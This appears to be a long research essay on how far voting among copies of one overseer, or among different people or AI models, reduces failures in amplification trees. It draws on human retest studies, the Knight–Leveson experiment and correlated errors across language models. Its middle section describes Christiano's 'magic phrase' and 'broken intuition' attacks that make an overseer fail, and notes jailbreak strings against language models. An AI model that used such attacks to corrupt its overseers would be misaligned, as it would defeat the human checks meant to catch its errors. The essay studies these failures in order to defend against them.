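People are inconsistent. Someone who misjudges the cost of a tunnel today might get it right tomorrow, and two copies of her with separate random events might disagree about it. Voting could then correct some of her failures without anyone knowing which questions cause them, which is useful because testers may never find them all. How many it can correct depends mainly on what share of her failures are deterministic.

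### The 1/β limit

Let ε be the overseer's average failure rate, and let β be the share of that rate that comes from her failure set. Questions in the failure set then make up a fraction βε of all questions. Every copy fails on them, so every vote does too, and the failure rate after voting is at least βε. However many copies vote, they can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of

ε / (βε) = 1/β

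The table assumes that a single copy fails on one question in a million.

| Deterministic share (β) | Largest possible improvement | Questions per failure after voting, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 million |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 billion |

Amdahl's law, a rule in parallel computing, has the same form. If a tenth of a program's work must run one step at a time, adding processors can't make the program more than ten times faster.

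A thousandfold improvement requires an overseer for whom at most one failure in a thousand is deterministic. Even then, a tree with a trillion distinct questions would contain about 1,000 failures. This limit is optimistic because it counts only questions with θ(x) = 1, whereas the voting floor includes every question that a copy gets wrong more than half the time. In the common-shock model of Anchan and Sen, in which all the copies sometimes share one outcome, β equals the correlation between the copies' failures. With their illustrative failure rate of 5.5% and correlation of 0.12, unlimited voting would leave about 0.7% of answers wrong, an eightfold improvement. The worst distribution with the same failure rate and correlation leaves 3.1% wrong, less than a twofold improvement.

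Designers can get an upper limit on β by asking questions twice. Let R be the share of the overseer's failures that recur when she gets the same question again. Deterministic failures always recur and random lapses sometimes do, so β cannot be larger than R. But R does not show what voting would achieve. All three of these overseers have R = 0.3:

| Where the failures arise | Failure rate after unlimited voting |
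|---|---|
| 30% in the failure set, the rest from lapses that almost never recur | 30% of the original |
| All on questions with θ(x) = 0.3 | 0 |
| 60% on questions with θ(x) just above 0.5, the rest from lapses that almost never recur | 120% of the original |

Voting makes the last overseer worse, although 70% of her failures disappear on a second attempt.

### How often people repeat their answers

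Some of the cleanest measurements of human inconsistency come from perception experiments that show participants the same stimuli twice. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* describes this double-pass method, which Burgess and Colborne used in 1988. On each trial, a participant might say which of two patches of visual noise contains a faint target. The same patches then appear again, often in a different order, and the researchers count how often the two answers match. In a typical experiment with two options, people give the same answer on roughly three trials in four, compared with one in two if they were guessing.

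Experimenters usually set the difficulty so that people are right about 75% of the time. If people also repeat their earlier answer on 75% of trials when they see the same images again, about half their errors recur. The two answers differ on a quarter of trials, and the first answer is the wrong one in half of those, or an eighth of all trials. Since a quarter of all first answers are wrong, both answers must be wrong on another eighth of trials. If every trial had the same 25% chance of error, only a quarter of errors would recur, so particular images must be misleading people consistently.

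Researchers also use these experiments to compare the variation inside a person with the noise in the picture. Burgess and Colborne estimated the internal variation at about 0.75 times the size of the external noise. Later work, with 40 participants and more than 400 estimates from sight and hearing, found an average of about 1.3. These figures imply that 37% to 64% of the variance in people's impressions comes from the stimulus and would recur if the same stimulus were presented again.

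These tasks are difficult by design, and a careful person presumably wavers less on ordinary questions. Natural images may also produce more consistent responses than artificial ones. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, had three people judge which of two patches from photographs of real places looked nearer. Each person saw 10,000 pairs twice. As the scenes became more uneven in depth, performance was limited more by the images and less by internal noise, and responses became more predictable. If reasoning works similarly, people might repeat their errors more consistently on complicated real questions than on tidy test questions, though an experiment on depth perception is weak evidence for that.

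Researchers in other fields often treat a person's response to each item as fixed. They usually do so in studies of lexical decision, where people judge whether a string of letters is a word, although most would admit that this is probably wrong. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the double-pass method to this task.

Fingerprint examiners' work is closer to an overseer's. They compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decide whether the same finger made both. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs matched. Examiners who had correctly declared a match the first time did so again 89% of the time.

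The retest deliberately included pairs that the examiners had got wrong. In 226 cases, an examiner had originally said that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The examiner repeated the error in 68 of them, or 30%. In 792 other cases, the examiner had not made this error on a matching pair the first time, and made it on the retest in only 3% of them. The errors were far from random, even though most did not recur.

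When examiners changed a wrong answer, the new answer was often not the right one. Of the examiners' 226 errors, 97 became "inconclusive", and in 14 cases the examiner now considered the mark unusable. Only 47, about a fifth, became correct matches. A vote among copies of such an examiner might therefore replace many wrong answers with no answer. That would still improve a tree, because the node above could ask for more information instead of relying on a mistake.

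The opposite error, matching prints from different people, was much rarer and could help convict an innocent person. Examiners made it six times in the original test. Ulery and colleagues retested four of those cases, and none of the errors recurred. Four is too few to show much, since if such errors recurred half the time, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four retests.

The examiners' difficulty ratings helped predict which correct decisions would change. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier, and 69% of those they had rated difficult. But the ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions would recur. Designers might likewise be able to use an overseer's difficulty ratings to find where her answers are unstable, but not to find her persistent mistakes.

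Repeated guesses at a number also show how much of a person's error persists. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. An immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later about a third as much.

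To see the limit of this method, suppose that a person's guesses miss the truth by a fixed amount b, plus random variation with variance σ². After k independent guesses, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/k

More guesses shrink the second term but do not change b². The 1/β limit applies again, where β is b²'s share of the squared error. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied 1.2 million guesses from three guessing competitions and found that averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging one guess each from two people. If the two people's errors were independent, averaging their guesses would halve the squared error, so β for one person would be close to one half. If they shared some of their errors, averaging would help less and β would be higher.

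### Why a retest is not a copy

Retests can make an overseer look more random than her copies will be, because her state changes from one retest to the next. If she fails a particular question whenever she is tired, retests on different days give mixed results, while copies made from a single snapshot all fail or all succeed.

Designers could recover some of this variation by scanning her on several days and letting the snapshots vote. If she is tired on one day in five, a vote of five snapshots fails on this question about 6% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 0.04%. If the designers know that tiredness is the cause, scanning her once after a good night's sleep is simpler. Several scans are more useful against causes nobody has noticed, but testers then have several versions of her to examine.

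Memory can reduce this randomness, since a person who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it. Vul and Pashler found that a second guess was more useful after a three-week delay, which fits this explanation, but the person may also have changed in that time. They also told participants to give a different guess, which forced some variation that copies might not show.

The fingerprint study gives some idea of how large these effects are. In the original test, some examiners saw the same crime-scene mark twice, usually about a week apart, and judged whether it was good enough to identify someone. Their second judgement matched their first 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, though Ulery and colleagues could not tell how much would have appeared within a minute.

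Double-pass experiments avoid much of this problem. Researchers can show participants the same noise patterns twice within a few minutes, usually without their noticing. This is about as close as a living person can come to being two copies from one snapshot, but each judgement takes only moments and involves little reasoning. A persuasive argument is much harder to retest, because someone it persuaded the first time already believes its conclusion when they read it again.

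### Varying the question

Designers can also leave the overseer as she is and vary what she reads. Christiano suggested asking about random variants of a question with many details changed, so that a problem with one formulation would not affect every copy. Suppose the overseer is fully deterministic, and let T(x) be a random rewording of question x. Her failure probability on the reworded question is

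θ_T(x) = P(v(T(x)) = 1)

where v is 1 if she fails and 0 if she does not. All the randomness now comes from the choice of wording. If 1 in 20 rewordings causes failure, a majority of five copies with independently chosen wordings fails about 0.1% of the time. If 19 in 20 cause failure, the same vote fails about 99.9% of the time.

The 1/β limit still applies, but β now counts only the failures on questions the overseer gets wrong in every wording. Rewording therefore helps if her failures depend on a question's wording, but does little if they depend on its meaning. An overseer who misunderstands tunnelling will give a bad estimate whether the question mentions a tunnel, an underground line or a bore.

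Rewording can also add risk. If the original wording was safe but 1 in 20 alternatives is not, five reworded votes introduce a 0.1% risk of failure. Designers should accept this risk only because they don't know which wordings are safe. The new wording must also preserve the right answer. If a copy of the overseer reads the original question to rephrase it, that copy may already have been exposed to whatever the rewording should remove.

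Varying the words should help in Christiano's "magic phrase" example, where an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase, so it might read the first few letters, guess the rest and fail before reaching the end. Nobody knows which phrase is dangerous, so the designers cannot block it.

His answer was to ensure that no copy reads the whole sentence. One copy might learn only that the sentence attributes a property to an object, and could ask other copies about the object and the property. Each copy can also choose its words partly at random. An attacker then has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves, which should be much harder than typing it. The phrase may still turn up by chance in a large tree, but voting can handle the resulting failures if they are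 rare.

This defence depends on the phrase being unusual. If the agent failed on something as common as "one more", Christiano thought it reasonable to give up, because the agent was never secure enough for the method to work.

The problem Christiano calls "broken intuition" is harder to fix. People sometimes answer a question from a gut feeling they cannot explain or break into steps. Christiano imagined questions that take twenty seconds to ask, which the person answers immediately with nothing to add. Most such answers may be sound, but a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could then make an important decision depend on that one reaction.

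Random variants of the question would show whether the overseer's reaction depended on an incidental detail. Christiano also proposed considering the question more abstractly, to look for signs that intuition might be unreliable there, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence instead of the final answer. If the intuition held up under these checks, he was unsure what grounds anyone would have for still calling it a vulnerability.

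That doubt is reasonable for questions about values, where the overseer's considered judgement may be the only standard. It is less convincing for questions of fact. She might say tunnels are cheap however the question is worded, and still be underestimating their cost by a factor of ten.

Christiano raised a similar possibility about arguments. An argument might persuade the overseer when it should not, and so might a summary of how she evaluated it, and a summary of how she evaluated that summary. More abstract descriptions would then never expose the mistake. He found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, but he accepted that one would limit his method.

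### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a formal version of voting over varied inputs, developed for image classifiers. Instead of classifying an image once, the user adds random noise to the pixels many times, classifies every noisy version and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of the noisy versions gives that answer, and p is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

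σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. At p = 0.95 the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.64σ, and at p = 0.999 up to 3.09σ. As p approaches one half, the guarantee shrinks to nothing.

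The guarantee works because two similar images have mostly the same noisy versions. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for rewordings. Suppose two questions x and x′ would lead to the same rewordings except for a share d of the probability. Their failure probabilities then satisfy

θ_T(x′) ≤ θ_T(x) + d

If 5% of the rewordings of x cause failure and d is 0.4, then at most 45% of the rewordings of x′ do, so a large enough vote still succeeds. To defeat the vote, an attacker must change the question enough to affect most of its rewordings. Discarding more of the original wording gives better protection, until the process starts to discard the meaning too.

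Smoothing remains one of the few ways to prove anything about how large image classifiers respond to small changes, although it needs many evaluations of each image. Similar guarantees are harder to prove for language. Researchers have proved them for changes such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, but not for every way of restating an argument. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models published in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the model's responses. It worked very well against nonsense strings that attackers had found by automated search, which resemble magic phrases, but less well against manipulation in ordinary prose.

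The guarantee also covers only whether an answer is stable. If 19 in 20 versions lead to the same wrong answer, smoothing protects that answer from small changes, including changes that might have corrected it.

### Repeated calls to one model

With a language model, researchers can repeat an attempt from the same starting state, without the effects of memory or mood. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return one move and the resulting position.

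At each step, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of error. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is about one in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The actual run required a lead of three and had no errors.

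Before this run, Meyerson and colleagues had tried the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging, but at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each pass would contain only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of errors recurred, the chance of seeing no repeats would be about 6%.

In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, particularly when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded both kinds of answer, because they tended to come from a model that had become confused. This reduced the shared errors, but a few steps remained unusually hard for no apparent reason.

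Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the sample errors from that step, the model read one list of disks from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk when disk 2 was on top. It then made an illegal move by placing disk 13 on that peg. Some answers wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end. Because votes had to match on both the move and the resulting position, the votes for this illegal move were split between two candidates. The correct answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing as the researchers drew more samples.

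For such steps, Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or varying it in some other way. They did not need this for the puzzle, where voting succeeded because the right answer was the most common one at every step.

Results in competition mathematics are less favourable. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested voting on 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. With eight attempts per problem, all using the same prompt, the model gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Nitarach then tried to make the attempts less alike by prompting the model to begin with small cases in some, work backwards in others, and classify the problem first in others.

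Two mixtures of the original prompt and the new strategies each scored 40, and an equal mixture of all four prompts scored 38. Runs with the unchanged prompt varied by a standard deviation of 1.7, so these scores show no clear gain or loss. A strategy of writing code first scored 41 in one run, then 38 and 34 when repeated. The three new strategies in the mixture scored 36, 37 and 39 when each was used for all eight attempts, so the extra variety came with weaker attempts.

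The puzzle and the olympiad differ mainly in how failures are distributed. In the puzzle, the model had a correct method and needed only to apply it once per call, so nearly all its errors were lapses that other votes could correct. In the olympiad, about 69% of individual attempts were right, but the success rate varied greatly between problems. Voting improved accuracy on problems the model usually solved and reduced it on those it usually got wrong.

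Few of the olympiad problems seem to belong to a true failure set. According to organisers' figures cited by Nitarach, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b produced at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems in the private set, and 100 attempts did so on about 49. The right answer was often among the attempts but outnumbered by wrong ones, so a judge who could recognise it would help more than additional votes.

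The kind of error may also matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in *Beyond Exponential Decay* in which slips in reasoning varied between attempts, while gaps in knowledge produced the same failure every time. They acknowledge that there is no numerical test for telling the two apart in advance. A designer usually finds out which kind she has by taking a vote across several attempts and seeing whether it helps.

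### What a correlated vote is worth

A common formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies that vote and ρ is the average correlation between two copies' failures. The formula comes from the variance of the share of copies that fail. For independent copies with failure rate ε, this variance is ε(1 − ε)/N. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which has the same effect on the variance as using fewer independent copies. In Nitarach's example, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent votes. As N grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ.

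Nitarach also estimated ρ from the olympiad results, problem by problem, and all 19 estimates were negative. He concluded that the attempts were already so different that varied prompts could not reduce the correlation any further. But his estimator gives the same result whatever the model does. Let v be the number of correct attempts out of N on one problem. The estimator compares the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, v(v − 1)/[N(N − 1)], with the square of the success rate, (v/N)². After simplification, the result is always

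−1/(N − 1)

With eight attempts this is −0.143, and with three it is −0.5, exactly as Nitarach reports. The calculation also leaves out problems that every attempt got wrong, where shared failures would be most visible. The test scores still show that his prompts did not help, but not that the model's errors were independent.

Even with an accurate ρ, the formula can be badly misleading about rare failures. It measures how much the share of failing copies varies, but a designer needs to know how often more than half of them fail. Suppose ε is one in a thousand, ρ is 0.1, and a tenth of failures are shared by all copies, as in the common-shock model. By the formula, 81 copies are worth nine independent votes, which would fail about once in 8 trillion questions. The real vote fails about once in 10,000 questions, roughly 800 million times as often, because all 81 copies fail together at that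 rate.

When failures are rare and arise in this way, ρ and β are almost equal, which makes the effective number of votes easy to misinterpret. With both at 0.1, that number can approach ten and the failure rate can fall by a factor of ten, but ten independent votes would reduce a small failure rate by far more.

Measuring ρ directly requires seeing two copies fail on the same question. If each copy fails on one question in a million and ρ is 0.1, both fail on about one question in 10 million. Testers who asked two copies 100 million questions would expect both to fail on about ten of them, and would need an outside standard to recognise those failures.

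## How much using different people helps

A misleading argument that persuades one person every time may not persuade another, and an engineer who has built tunnels is unlikely to repeat a layman's mistake about their cost. Several different people might therefore correct failures that no number of copies of one person could. The benefit depends on how much their failures overlap, and the overlap can be large even among people who have never met.

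### Why separate work does not ensure separate failures

Let θ(x) now be the share of a group that fails on question x, and suppose that each member always answers a given question the same way. Pick two members independently. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all questions gives the result that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

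Here p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ(x) across questions. If the two failures were independent, both would occur with probability p². A variance cannot be negative, so the actual probability is at least p², and it is higher whenever some questions are harder than others.

Suppose 1% of questions are hard, a tenth of the group gets each hard question wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. The average failure rate is one in a thousand, so two people would both fail on one question in a million if their failures were independent. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the hard questions, which is one in 10,000 of all questions, a hundred times as often. Identical copies are the extreme case because their θ(x) is always 0 or 1. The variance is then p(1 − p), and the formula gives p as the chance that both fail, so the second copy never catches the first one's mistake.

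Members in this model don't see each other's work, but their failures are still correlated. A question that one member gets wrong is probably hard, so the next member is more likely to get it wrong too. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, use the model to describe the "mental blind spots" that people acquire from similar schools and reference books. Keeping people apart stops them from passing mistakes to one another, but it doesn't remove the blind spots they already share.

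Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two groups, A and B, with one member drawn from each:

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both groups, and negative if questions that are hard for one group tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, suppose accountants fail only on the 1% of questions about ground conditions, engineers fail only on another 1% about bonds, and a fifth of the group fails on each such question. Each group then has a failure rate of 0.2%, so if failures were independent, an engineer and an accountant would both fail on four questions in a million. In this example they never fail together, because no question is hard for both.

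Designers should care more about finding people with different weaknesses than about finding people who work separately. They could also ask for different methods, so that one person estimates a tunnel's cost from comparable projects and another from labour and materials. Neither precaution helps much against a persuasive argument unrelated to anyone's profession.

Even well-chosen people usually share some instructions, which can make them fail together. Suppose two people each fail on a question 10% of the time, independently, so both fail 1% of the time. The designers then issue a clarification. Nine times in ten it is right and lowers each person's chance of failing to 1%, but one time in ten it is wrong and raises that chance to 90%. Each person still fails about 10% of the time, but both now fail together about 8% of the time. Someone who checked only individual failure rates would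 miss this increase.

Salako and Strigini argue that letting the people communicate can still be worthwhile, because a correction that lowers everyone's failure rate enough can outweigh the extra correlation. The Boeing 777's developers decided against diverse application software because they thought isolating the teams would impede communication. Salako and Strigini object that this overlooks the options between complete isolation and no diversity, which may be better than either.

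### One hundred people

Designers can use a diverse group in an amplification tree in two ways, with very different effects. Suppose they have 100 people, each of whom fails on one question in a million, and no two of whom fail on the same question. The designers could assign one randomly chosen person to each node, or have several people answer the same question and vote.

| Who answers | Average failure rate | Share of questions that can fail |
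|---|---|---|
| One person throughout | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A random person at each node | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Three different people, by vote | 0 | 0 |
| The same vote, if a tenth of each failure set is common to all | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

Random seating doesn't lower the average number of failed nodes, because a hundred times as many questions can fail, but each fails at only about one in a hundred of its nodes. It can, however, make a tree with no failures much less likely. In a tree with 100,000 distinct questions, each asked at 1,000 nodes, the expected number of failed nodes is 100 either way. With one person throughout, the tree has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. With random seating, about ten of the questions can fail, each almost certainly fails somewhere, and the chance of no failures falls to about one in 22,000.

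Random seating does have two advantages. An attacker has a hundred times as many dangerous inputs to choose from, but each one works at only one node in a hundred. If the operator reruns the tree with a new seating, a different person answers at 99% of the nodes that failed. Comparing the runs node by node therefore exposes nearly every failure, whereas a rerun with copies of one person would expose none.

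A vote of three different people removes all the failures, because no question defeats two of them. The Eckhardt–Lee formula still gives a rate of one joint failure per 100 million questions for two members, because it assumes they are drawn independently. Independent draws from a group of 100 pick the same person twice 1% of the time, and both members can fail only in those draws. A designer with a small group should therefore make sure the voters are different people.

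If a tenth of the questions each person fails on are the same for everyone, the vote still fails on one question in 10 million. Adding the other 97 people to the panel would not change this.

Real failure sets would also partly overlap. If 30 of the 100 people fail on a question, a vote of three lowers the chance of failure only from 30% to about 21%, but a vote of 61 cannot fail, because 30 people are not a majority of 61. Large panels are therefore most useful on questions that a sizeable minority fail. They make failure more likely on questions that most of the group fail, and those questions set the voting floor.

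### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known experiment on how far people's failures overlap comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a majority vote of the outputs decides the result. Its advocates expected programs written independently to fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

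Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program examined radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests, a different set for each student. All 27 programs then ran on the same million test cases, and a program failed a case if any of its 241 results for that case differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

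Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 shared failures would have been expected.

The shared mistakes were mostly misconceptions about mathematics. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Every common fault they had analysed involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. The students gave similar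 answers to a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest.

Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

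In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA studies had never tested independence. The main UCLA study counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. It also gave programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for diversity. A NASA study of 20 programs reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, using a method close to UCLA's and with one of the critics on its team.

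Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. Their critics may be right that a more careful process would produce fewer shared failures, but the critics had no experiment to show it. Knight and Leveson's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one application, and said explicitly that this did not make N-version programming useless.

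Their own figures show that voting worked rather well. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote of three would have failed on about one. Correlation therefore removed most of the benefit expected in theory, but voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 18. A vote of all 27 programs would have been right every time, since no more than eight of them failed on any one case.

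### The same task for AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, June 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the original specification. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests were then run on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
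|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | About 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but votes among them failed about three times as often. This happened even though the agents' programs had only 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures, compared with about ten times for the students'. In those figures, an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which eighteen fail.

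The figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so θ(x) is about 0.375 there. On those inputs, a vote of three fails 31% of the time, only slightly less often than a single program. Most of the fall from 387 to 131 came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times.

Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures, and they regard their results as strong evidence for the method. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two flawless programs, which guarantees a flawless majority. A customer who could identify a flawless program would not need the vote, but customers usually can't, and voting does protect them against an unlucky choice.

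The main shared mistake was again geometric. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from every agent system except Codex, so changing the language or the vendor evidently did little to prevent it.

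The student experiment is more relevant to human overseers, because people reasoned separately about a hard problem and some of them made the same error. But the programs were short, and students wrote them. The failures were also honest mistakes, and neither experiment shows whether an argument that corrupts one person would corrupt another.

### Errors that AI models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models with different makers and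 designs. A designer who recruits only the best models may therefore get a less varied panel than expected.

How often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong is a separate measure from how often they fail on the same question. Two models could rarely fail on the same question, yet give the same answer whenever both are wrong. To work out the effect on a vote, a designer needs to know how many models fail on each question.

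*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 models answered 95 questions correctly, and all 15 failed on only five. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

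Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not help. Voting would help somebody who did not know which model was best. But a designer who has chosen an overseer carefully may lose accuracy by letting weaker members outvote that overseer.

All the models failed together on at most 1.6% of the questions, while the vote failed on 15.7%. So at least one model had the right answer on most of the questions the vote got wrong. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. They referred to documents the models had not seen or to rulings made after their training, and one contained an error. A group of human lawyers without the documents would have failed on those too.

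Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 models that had to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They assumed that each model's verdict depends on a hidden score, which combines something common to all the models with something of its own. The correlation between two models' hidden scores, ρ, was about 0.6 for models from different families and close to 1 for repeated samples from one model. In a simple version of their theory, where all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

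Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is the accuracy of one member and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With ρ = 0.6, members who are wrong 20% of the time form a committee that is wrong about 14% of the time, however large it grows.

The formula predicts a much larger improvement when failures are rare. If each member fails once in a million questions and ρ is still 0.6, the unlimited committee fails about four times in 10 billion, an improvement of more than 2,000 times. In the example of the 100 people, with the same individual failure rate, the improvement was only tenfold. The difference comes from the assumed shape of the hidden scores, which makes it very unusual for nearly everyone to fail the same question. Tests with error rates of 10% or 20% cannot show whether this is still true when each person fails only once in a million questions.

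These results apply most directly to trees whose nodes are models. Unlike models, human overseers have not all learned from much the same text, so their failures may overlap less. However, developers who wanted 100 different overseers would probably train models to imitate 100 people, and might well train each model from the same base model. The imitators could then share failures that none of the people had.

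### Errors that people share

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), compared people with image-recognition networks on the same pictures. In the three main experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures were silhouettes, some were line drawings, and some combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers measured how consistently two viewers erred on the same pictures:

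κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both viewers are right or both are wrong, and the expected figure assumes they err independently. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures.

The average κ between two people ranged from 0.32 to 0.48 across these experiments and another with ordinary photographs. It was highest for silhouettes, which people identified correctly about 75% of the time. Two viewers with that accuracy and a κ of 0.48 would both be wrong on about 15% of pictures, compared with 6% if they erred independently. Each would also get wrong about 61% of the pictures that the other got wrong. People share many errors on such pictures, though this may be because a silhouette leaves out detail that anyone would need.

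The networks were more alike than the people, with a κ between 0.45 and 0.67. Wenger and Kenett (2025) later reported a similar pattern in language models, whose responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This is some reason to expect a panel of people to help more than a panel of models, although creative tasks have no wrong answers, so the study could not measure shared errors.

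κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for the pictures with conflicting textures. A person and a network might therefore check each other better than two people or two networks would, at least on such pictures. This is less clear for a person and a modern language model, which learns from what people write and may pick up their misconceptions.

The experiments show that people's errors overlap more than chance would predict. But naming a silhouette takes a moment and involves no argument, so we can't use the results to estimate how much errors would overlap among overseers who spend an hour on a cost estimate. The failures that matter in a large tree might also be a thousand or a million times rarer than these errors, and no one has measured how much people share failures that rare.

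### Disagreement as a warning

Correcting a failure by vote takes at least three people, but two can reveal a failure by disagreeing. Knight and Leveson describe aircraft and railway systems that compare two programs in this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals and turned the lights red if the results differed.

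In the example of the 100 people, comparing any two people's answers would reveal all their failures if they never failed on the same case. If a tenth of each person's failures are shared by everyone, the comparison reveals the other nine-tenths but misses the shared ones, assuming both people give the same wrong answer in those cases.

Two people who both fail may still give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would show that there is an error. On the multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues studied, this would happen in about 40% of the cases where both models failed. It would happen much less often on the Colombian questions, where failing models usually chose the same wrong option. Open-ended questions allow a wider range of wrong answers, though a common misconception can still lead two people to the same one.

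Disagreement could also help designers map the failure sets. Each time they settle a disagreement by checking a measurement or a record, they identify a question that at least one person gets wrong.

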